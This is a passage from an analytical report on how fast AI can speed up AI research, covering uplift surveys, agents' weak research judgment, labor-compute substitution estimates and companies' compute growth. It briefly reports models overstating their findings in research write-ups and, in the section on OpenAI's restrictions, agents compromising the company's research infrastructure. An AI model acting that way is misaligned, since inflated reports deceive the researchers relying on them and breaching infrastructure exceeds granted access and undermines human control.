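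If Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift by as much as the developers in METR's trial, an answer of 4 would mean a true uplift of about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error from people who use agents all day, but the adjustment shows that the poll and Kwa's calculation may be consistent.

An uplift of 12 is harder to believe. Under Greenblatt's formulas from the previous section, it would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, but METR measured 1.9 times at Anthropic. Either staff were describing something other than uplift across their whole job, or extra labor helps less than Greenblatt assumes.

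Greenblatt had already questioned the figure of 4 in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research. He guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He doubted the higher figure partly because he thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. He also cited Anthropic's statement that AI would need to provide roughly ten times as much uplift to double the pace of overall progress. If the current uplift were really 4, a company whose staff all worked 40 times as fast would progress only twice as fast, which Greenblatt found very hard to believe. He suspected that the survey mostly captured a general impression.

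He also pointed out that people can mean several things by productivity. Suppose an engineer spends a morning with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken two weeks by hand. AI made that work about 20 times faster. But the engineer would never have spent two weeks on a dashboard, so the company gains only what the dashboard is worth.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, cutting one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of research would greatly exaggerate the productivity gain.

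Greenblatt's guess is not a measurement either, and it is lower than Kwa's method would give for the same period. Code output in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times its old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4 under the basic formula. The two estimates differ mainly in the share of new code counted as valuable.

METR criticized a separate Anthropic survey in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing needed to change. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the model in question posed very little risk of this kind, but based that judgment partly on other evidence.

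OpenAI asked 101 of its staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person counts for about 1.7. This is a parallel measure, since it compares agents with extra colleagues. Converting it with the team-size exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 from the previous section gives a serial uplift of only about 1.3 to 1.4. People might answer differently if they had to choose which colleagues to lose, but they were at least comparing agents with something whose value they know.

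### What agents still do badly

Agents do best when someone else has chosen the goal and there is a score to improve. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic can't necessarily speed up its real training runs by as much.

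Inventing something new is much harder for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also made their results sound better than they were in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

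Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. With only two questions, the study can't show how often agents fail at such work, but it does show that finished code and a finished paper can hide poor research.

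In a more encouraging example from April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Training the strong model on the weak model's answers gives worse results than training it on correct answers, and the agents had to close that gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

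Anthropic also tried to test research judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time.

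These figures show improvement between models, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### Why judgment limits the gain from cheap code

Suppose a researcher has enough chips for ten experiments a month, and one in five of their ideas works. That produces two improvements a month. Now suppose an agent can propose and code a hundred ideas a month, but only one in fifty works. The chips can still run only ten experiments. If the researcher tests ten of the agent's ideas each month, chosen at random, they will find an average of one improvement every five months. Testing all hundred would produce two improvements a month, the same as before,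 but would need ten times the compute.

The researcher could instead read all hundred ideas and choose the most promising ones. This might well beat working alone, but the researcher's time and judgment would limit how much the agent could contribute, and better coding tools would not raise that limit.

Checking results takes judgment too. When an agent overstates its findings, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, someone has to work out which findings are real. OpenAI had this problem when it released a large set of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a mistaken claim about how to train a model may only become obvious after an expensive training run.

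Anthropic argues that agents' weak judgment is less of an obstacle than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. If people only have to set the direction, each person can oversee far more work. By Amdahl's law, if setting the direction used to take 5% of a researcher's time and AI did everything else, the researcher could get up to 20 times as much done.

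The limit depends heavily on that 5%. If choosing problems, interpreting results and deciding what to trust used to take 30% of the time, the limit is about 3.3. These tasks may also take longer now, because agents produce more ideas to choose between and more results to check. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

The limit will rise if agents' judgment improves. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In the example above, with no extra chips, an agent whose ideas worked one time in five would match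 the researcher's two improvements a month, and one whose ideas worked two times in five would make four.

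## Can research labor replace compute?

Research labor can replace some compute, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. A fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research speed only if σ is below 1. The main attempt to estimate σ from the behavior of AI companies produced one figure above 1 and one below it.

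### What companies bought when compute got cheaper

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined people and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if they could easily substitute it for people, and kept the ratio about the same if they needed the two in fixed proportions.

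If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the CES formula implies a simple relation:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company buys about three times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted this relation to their data and got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

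They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its frontier models, which is research compute divided by training compute. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as those models grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

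A made-up example shows why the answer changes when compute is measured in experiments the size of a training run instead of in operations. Suppose compute gets ten times cheaper, training runs get 100 times larger, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in operations, the company bought 100 times as much after a tenfold price cut, so compute looks like an excellent substitute for people. But an experiment the size of a training run now costs ten times as much, and the company runs the same number of them per employee. It paid the higher price instead of running fewer experiments, which suggests that people can't easily replace them.

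### How far to trust the estimates

The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are from DeepMind. Many of the inputs are partly guesswork. Financial statements show what DeepMind paid its staff through 2023 and what OpenAI paid from 2016 to 2018, but most of the other wage figures come from job postings, Glassdoor and similar sources. The compute prices rely on guesses about which chips each company was using, and the headcounts include people who do no research.

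Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ, counting operations | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the last figure for operations is below 1, so compute would eventually limit research. The limit would be loose, though, because with equal weights on labor and compute, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the baseline speed.

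The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This means the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

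Companies may also have bought more compute because they learned that larger models work better, and might have done so even if the price hadn't fallen.

Even a perfect estimate for 2014 to 2024 would be hard to apply to a company full of AI researchers. Compute became plentiful relative to people in those years, but AI researchers would make labor plentiful relative to compute, perhaps by a factor of thousands. They might also think faster or better than current staff, whereas Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as identical.

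### The case that compute is a hard limit

Because there is so little evidence from AI companies, Epoch AI argued that expectations should be based on the rest of the economy, where labor and capital are often complements. Adding workers to a factory whose machines are all busy raises output little, and the same may be true of adding researchers to a lab whose chips are all busy. Epoch AI cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ is 0.7 in US manufacturing. It concluded that an AI takeoff driven only by software would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

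Tom Davidson of Forethought, who disagrees, worked out what σ = 0.7 would mean for research speed. With equal weights on labor and compute, research could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers a company had. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

AI companies' spending also suggests that experiments are hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can borrow ideas from companies with more compute. If reading about a good idea were enough to use it, they could have saved much of that money.

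Davidson gives several reasons to doubt the comparison with factories. Most of the estimates cover short periods in which the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, possibly because firms invent ways of working that make better use of whichever input they have more of. Fast AI workers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks instead of decades, but they would have to find out which new ways of working are effective, and that could take compute too.

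These objections weaken the case for 0.7 but don't establish a better figure. Davidson's best guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times the current speed. He chooses this range mainly because he finds lower ceilings implausible, given everything a very large and capable research staff could do to save compute.

### Smaller experiments

The most direct way to save compute is to test ideas on small models. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, it would help them as much as having ten times as many chips.

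One objection is that the most valuable ideas work best on large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a small version of GPT-2, where three widely used improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson concludes that developing and confirming the biggest advances took a lot of compute.

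Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main improvements on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. At the scale of 2023 models, they could explain a gain of about 3,400-fold, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data.

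However, an idea that works best on large models can still look good on small ones. Greenblatt points out that researchers originally found the Transformer using runs of about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly ten million times smaller than the frontier runs of 2025. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this. Their models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, but the Transformer still needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A researcher with only small models could have seen that the Transformer was better and that its lead was growing.

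The Transformer is a biased example because it is a well-known success. An idea that looked useless on small models, and that nobody tried on a large one, would not appear in any history of AI. Researchers also can't tell from the successes how many other ideas looked just as good at small scale and then failed.

Davidson takes the steady algorithmic progress of the past decade as a sign that frontier-size experiments are not a bottleneck. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because although the world as a whole could run fewer of these experiments, a leading company could have kept running as many as before if its chip supply grew as fast as its training runs. Josephson also replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more compute than most researchers have ever had.

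### Getting more from each experiment

Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Davidson thinks this undermines the whole argument for a bottleneck, since software progress would keep increasing the number of experiments a company can run.

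However, the same method also lets the company train a better frontier model. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, each one uses as much compute as before, and the company can't run any more of them. The extra experiments are useful only if researchers can keep learning from models well behind the company's best.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. Suppose one experiment in five leads to an improvement. If researchers always chose correctly, they would find five times as many improvements with the same chips. Or suppose they chose no better but could spot each failure a tenth of the way through and stop it. Ten experiments would then use as much compute as 2.8 full ones, so the company could run about 3.6 times as many. The two gains don't multiply, because a team that never picks a bad idea has no failing runs to stop.

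In this example, better selection gives a gain of at most five. To go further, researchers would need ideas that are each worth more, and nobody knows how much better ideas could get.

AI researchers expect fairly large gains. Those interviewed by Forethought guessed that abundant AI labor could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast despite limited compute, though they were very uncertain. In another survey, which Davidson cites, eight researchers were asked how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, skill can make up for a lot of missing compute. But today's agents are much better at writing code than at deciding what to test, so most of this gain hasn't happened yet.

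### Taking the easiest route

Davidson argues that the CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, when there may be several routes to better AI. Some routes, such as improving the tools and instructions that surround a finished model, need few large experiments. If labor can replace compute on even one good route, a company can take that one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made progress in roughly this way when export controls limited its access to the best chips. According to Josephson, DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek needed less compute because it used a more efficient design and less precise arithmetic. But these figures leave out the experiments DeepSeek needed to find and test its methods, so they show that good ideas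 can replace training compute, not that labor can replace experiments. Josephson adds that the most valuable of these methods work best at large scale.

Progress can also slow once the easy improvements have been made. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the two parts cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could therefore cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts it can't improve make up most of the cost.

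They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Davidson's argument therefore needs a research direction that takes little compute to explore and keeps producing gains for long enough to matter. Directions that need little compute are easy to name, but it is much harder to know in advance how long their gains will continue.

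### What the past rules out

Greenblatt's point that compute has grown much faster than labor also counts against a low ceiling. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred million) between 2012 and 2025. The number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or four orders of magnitude, but he thinks this amounts to only about two after allowing for the problems of large teams.

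If labor and compute were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left one of them almost useless at some point. The CES formula shows how extreme this would be. Suppose that labor and compute were equally important in 2025, and that since 2012 labor had grown a hundredfold and compute a hundred-million-fold. Doubling the research labor of 2012 would then have had these effects:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on research speed in 2025 | Gain from doubling labor in 2012 |
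| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 0.2% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 4% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 14% |
| 0 | 1 | None | 41% |

The first row is roughly the manufacturing estimate. It implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made almost no difference, which is very hard to believe. If the two inputs were instead equally important in 2012, doubling compute in 2025 would have sped up research by only 0.2%, and AI companies would have been wasting enormous sums on chips for experiments.

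This is a strong argument against the simplest version of a low ceiling, but it doesn't rule out that labor and compute are weak complements, since a 14% gain from doubling the number of researchers isn't absurd. A σ of 0.91 would hardly slow the first few years of faster research, but it would matter if AI labor kept growing.

The argument is also weak if the scarce input is frontier-size experiments. The number of these a company can run has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude, because training runs have grown too. Labor and experiments could therefore have stayed roughly in balance, even if they are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate is for this version of the bottleneck.

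Labor might also help a great deal up to some point and then stop helping, no matter how much compute there is. Researchers may eventually reach the best possible design for an experiment, after which more thought adds nothing. Greenblatt accepts that a formula of this kind could justify a low limit on the gains from more labor. He is skeptical because the limit would have to lie just above the level of today's researchers. Past experience can't rule this out, though, since no company has ever had much more labor than it does now.

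### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized experiment that would give different teams different amounts of labor and compute. The experiment would avoid many of these problems, and using AI agents instead of people would make it cheaper.

Agents would also let experimenters vary the amount of labor over a very wide range. This range is necessary because different values of σ close to 1 give clearly different results only when labor increases greatly. No company could hire a thousand times as many people, but it could let agents work a thousand times as long on each decision. The result would apply only to current agents, and could understate what better researchers would do with the same chips.

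Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the evidence they wanted from companies. They also wrote that it is unclear whether researchers need more compute for experiments as training runs grow. To answer that, an experiment would have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve, as well as the teams' labor and compute.

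Researchers have made more progress on whether small experiments predict the results of larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. They found that small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they could predict the larger model's loss accurately. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, so a search this large is practical.

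Lourie and colleagues then applied the method to the old problem of where to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range. The field took nearly three years to settle this. The team reached the accepted answer with about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. This is some of the best evidence that careful work can replace large experiments, and much of that work is repetitive enough for agents to do.

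The study falls well short of showing that a company can do without large experiments. The researchers already knew the right answer, and one way of extending their curves favored the other design at sizes beyond those they tested. Predictions became unreliable at much larger sizes, and DeepSeek-V3 has 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Researchers also can't rely on the method to judge whether a new mix of training data will produce a better model, because a lower loss on different data doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

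## How much compute do AI companies have for research, and how fast is it growing?

The leading AI companies have roughly tripled or quadrupled their compute each year, and they use about half or more of it to develop models. This growth speeds up research whether or not AI helps the researchers. If labor is a poor substitute for compute, AI's help would also speed up research much less without this growth.

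OpenAI is the only frontier company that has disclosed its total compute over several years. It measured this compute by electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster than its electrical power, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak processing power. These are its middle estimates for the end of each year, with the 2024 figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic coming from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026):

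| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7 times |

Meta's AI lab had about 1 million at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million.

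The growth figures are less certain than the totals for 2025. Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's compute went to DeepMind in 2024, and its 2025 figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud bills instead of its power use, the total for 2025 hardly changed, but the total for 2024 rose to about 0.51 million. By that estimate, OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025 rather than 4.5.

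Spending on compute continued to rise quickly in 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. The amount of compute this money buys depends on prices. AI chips have usually become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. A company that spends four times as much gets 5.2 times the compute if chips become 30% more cost-effective, but only 3.1 times if rental prices rise by 30%.

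### What limits the growth

A company can get more compute by using newly made chips or by outbidding the current users of existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from a few cloud companies. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to other AI companies and to uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see on social media. The world's total roughly tripled that year. If the two companies keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will grow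 by a third each year, from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

Chip production was a clear limit in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit, not the supply of processors themselves. Epoch AI found that the total processing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute.

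There is less evidence about power and construction. If companies had nowhere to plug in their chips, the chips should spend longer in storage. But at the cloud company CoreWeave, the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it fell from about three months in May 2025 to a matter of weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave is only one company, though, and the figure excludes the time it takes to build a data center and connect it to the grid. A shortage of chips, buildings or electricity could each have caused the rise in rental prices, so the rise doesn't show which of them is scarce.

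Money does not seem to be the immediate limit on AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studied Anthropic's expansion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years and Amazon $100 billion over ten years.

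But this growth shows some signs of strain. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the chipmaker Broadcom is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Growth at this pace already depends on other companies carrying some of the risk.

On current evidence, chip production is the first limit on compute growth, and money could become the next within a few years. To quadruple the world's compute every year, buyers would have to quadruple the amount they add each year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective annually, spending has to roughly triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, which is over 8% of today's world GDP. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically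 speeds up the economy. If spending stopped growing, the stock of compute would still increase for years, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### How companies divide their compute

The formulas for research speed depend on R&D compute, which can grow at a different rate from a company's total compute. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4 times, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Its spending on R&D compute grew only 1.6 times, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, because a larger share of the bill went to serving customers.

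Anthropic seems to have shifted its compute spending toward R&D. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025. Tadepalli argues that this kind of growth explains much of the company's recent acceleration.

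Only a small part of R&D compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), two much smaller companies that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
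| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training data generated by other models). The companies haven't published how much they spend on each. But most of the money clearly goes to finding out what works, which fits Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains.

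Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the number of operations in each run, worked out how many chip-hours it would need, and multiplied by a rental price:

cost = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The cost estimates assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The most pessimistic combination makes a run nearly five times as expensive as the most optimistic one, so the percentages have wide margins of error. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, and falls to 12.2% without it.

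These are shares of spending, so they understate the share of operations that goes to final runs. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, whereas a final run keeps them busy. If a final run uses its chips twice as efficiently as other research, 10% of the money pays for about 18% of the operations.

If OpenAI still spends about a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final training runs, then of every 100 chips it rents, about 50 serve customers, 5 train the final models and 45 do the rest of the research. Canceling every final run would give the rest of the research only about 11% more compute. Taking chips away from customers would free up far more, but customers help pay for the chips.

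### Agents and experiments compete for chips

AI agents add to the demand for R&D compute. An agent writing code uses a chip much as a model attempting tasks during reinforcement learning does, since both generate long stretches of text. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for companies to report their compute that puts coding agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning attempts in one category, internal inference. A company can use the same chips for any of these, for training or for serving customers.

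Running agents for 1,000 researchers who each spend the median amount at OpenAI would take roughly 3% to 6% of the company's R&D compute. The median OpenAI researcher spends $2,400 a day on agents at list prices, which would pay for 50 H100s running day and night at $2 per chip-hour. List prices include a profit, so the agents probably use fewer chips, perhaps 25 if half the price is profit. The 1,000 researchers would therefore need 25,000 to 50,000 chips, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s for R&D at the end of 2025. The true share could be higher, because the heaviest users spend almost ten times as much as the median.

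In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how it divided its R&D compute during one week in July. About 12% went to AI-driven R&D and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% may include compute for experiments that agents started, as well as compute for running the agents themselves. The week may also have been unrepresentative.

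If agents become more useful, companies will want to give them a larger share of research chips. Suppose a company has 100 research chips and uses 10 of them for agents. Its supply of research chips then triples, and the agents' share rises to 40%. The company now has 180 chips for everything else, only twice the 90 it had before. The agents would have to make up for this by choosing better experiments or running each one with less compute.

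Companies with more compute can also run more AI researchers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the advantage was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to grow within a few years. This advantage could widen the gap in capabilities between companies even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted its new models

Two security problems in the summer of 2026 led to something close to a natural experiment at OpenAI. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down its container service, which provides the isolated environments where models run code during training. OpenAI soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions, but it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The compute it used for reinforcement learning fell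 sharply while teams adapted.

On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions only to its Astra models, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers had to run them in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

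These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the chips before August 7. For every 100 chips in use before that date, Astra's number fell from about 25 to 10 and the number for other models rose from about 75 to 88, so the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips, since more of them might otherwise have stood idle. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls, and researchers told it they had found other uses for their chips. If someone restricted one model to slow down AI research, much of that model's compute would therefore probably move to other models.

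However, the data on how the company allocated its chips don't measure what it learned from using them. Once a company has paid for chips, it has reason to use them even for experiments of little value. The allocation would look the same whether running experiments on a weaker model would have been almost as useful as running them on Astra or much less useful.

The baseline for the comparison is also unusual, because most of the compute for Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Much of the work that shrank after August 7 may therefore not have been ordinary capabilities research. And when OpenAI shut down a service that many teams relied on in July, researchers couldn't simply switch to another model. Since total compute barely changed in August, the episode can't show how much research would slow down if a company lost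 chips, or whether extra labor could replace them.

### What a compute slowdown might do

By contrast, a shortage of new chips would leave companies with less compute for every model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to predict the effects in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. By METR's measurements, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

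In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. Because each further improvement in the algorithms takes more compute to find, steady algorithmic progress needs steady growth in compute. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates in the past, the model implies a simple rule:

growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

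If compute went from tripling each year to growing by a factor of 1.7 each year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about 6.4 doublings, so it would take nearly seven and a half years rather than under four.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute, in which growth slows. They found that AI models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is so long because slower compute growth both makes training runs smaller than they would have been and delays better algorithms.

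The forecast depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute, with no role for labor. Under this assumption, if compute stopped growing, each algorithmic improvement would take longer to find than the last, even with a million excellent AI researchers. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. The seven-year delay is therefore not evidence that such an acceleration can't happen.

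The assumption is hard to test with past data, because the number of AI researchers grew along with compute. A model in which both matter could fit the same steady trend but predict a shorter delay, since AI labor could keep growing after the supply of chips slows. How much shorter depends on how much AI adds to research and how much of the missing compute labor can replace.

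## Are improvements to AI software getting harder to find?

Improvements to AI software seem to be getting harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that between late 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year. They assume that the rate of software progress was constant over that period, which fits the existing evidence, though they call that evidence weak. If each improvement took no more work than the last, the extra research should have made progress much faster.

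AI tools add even more research labor. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the difficulty rises.

### The growth equation

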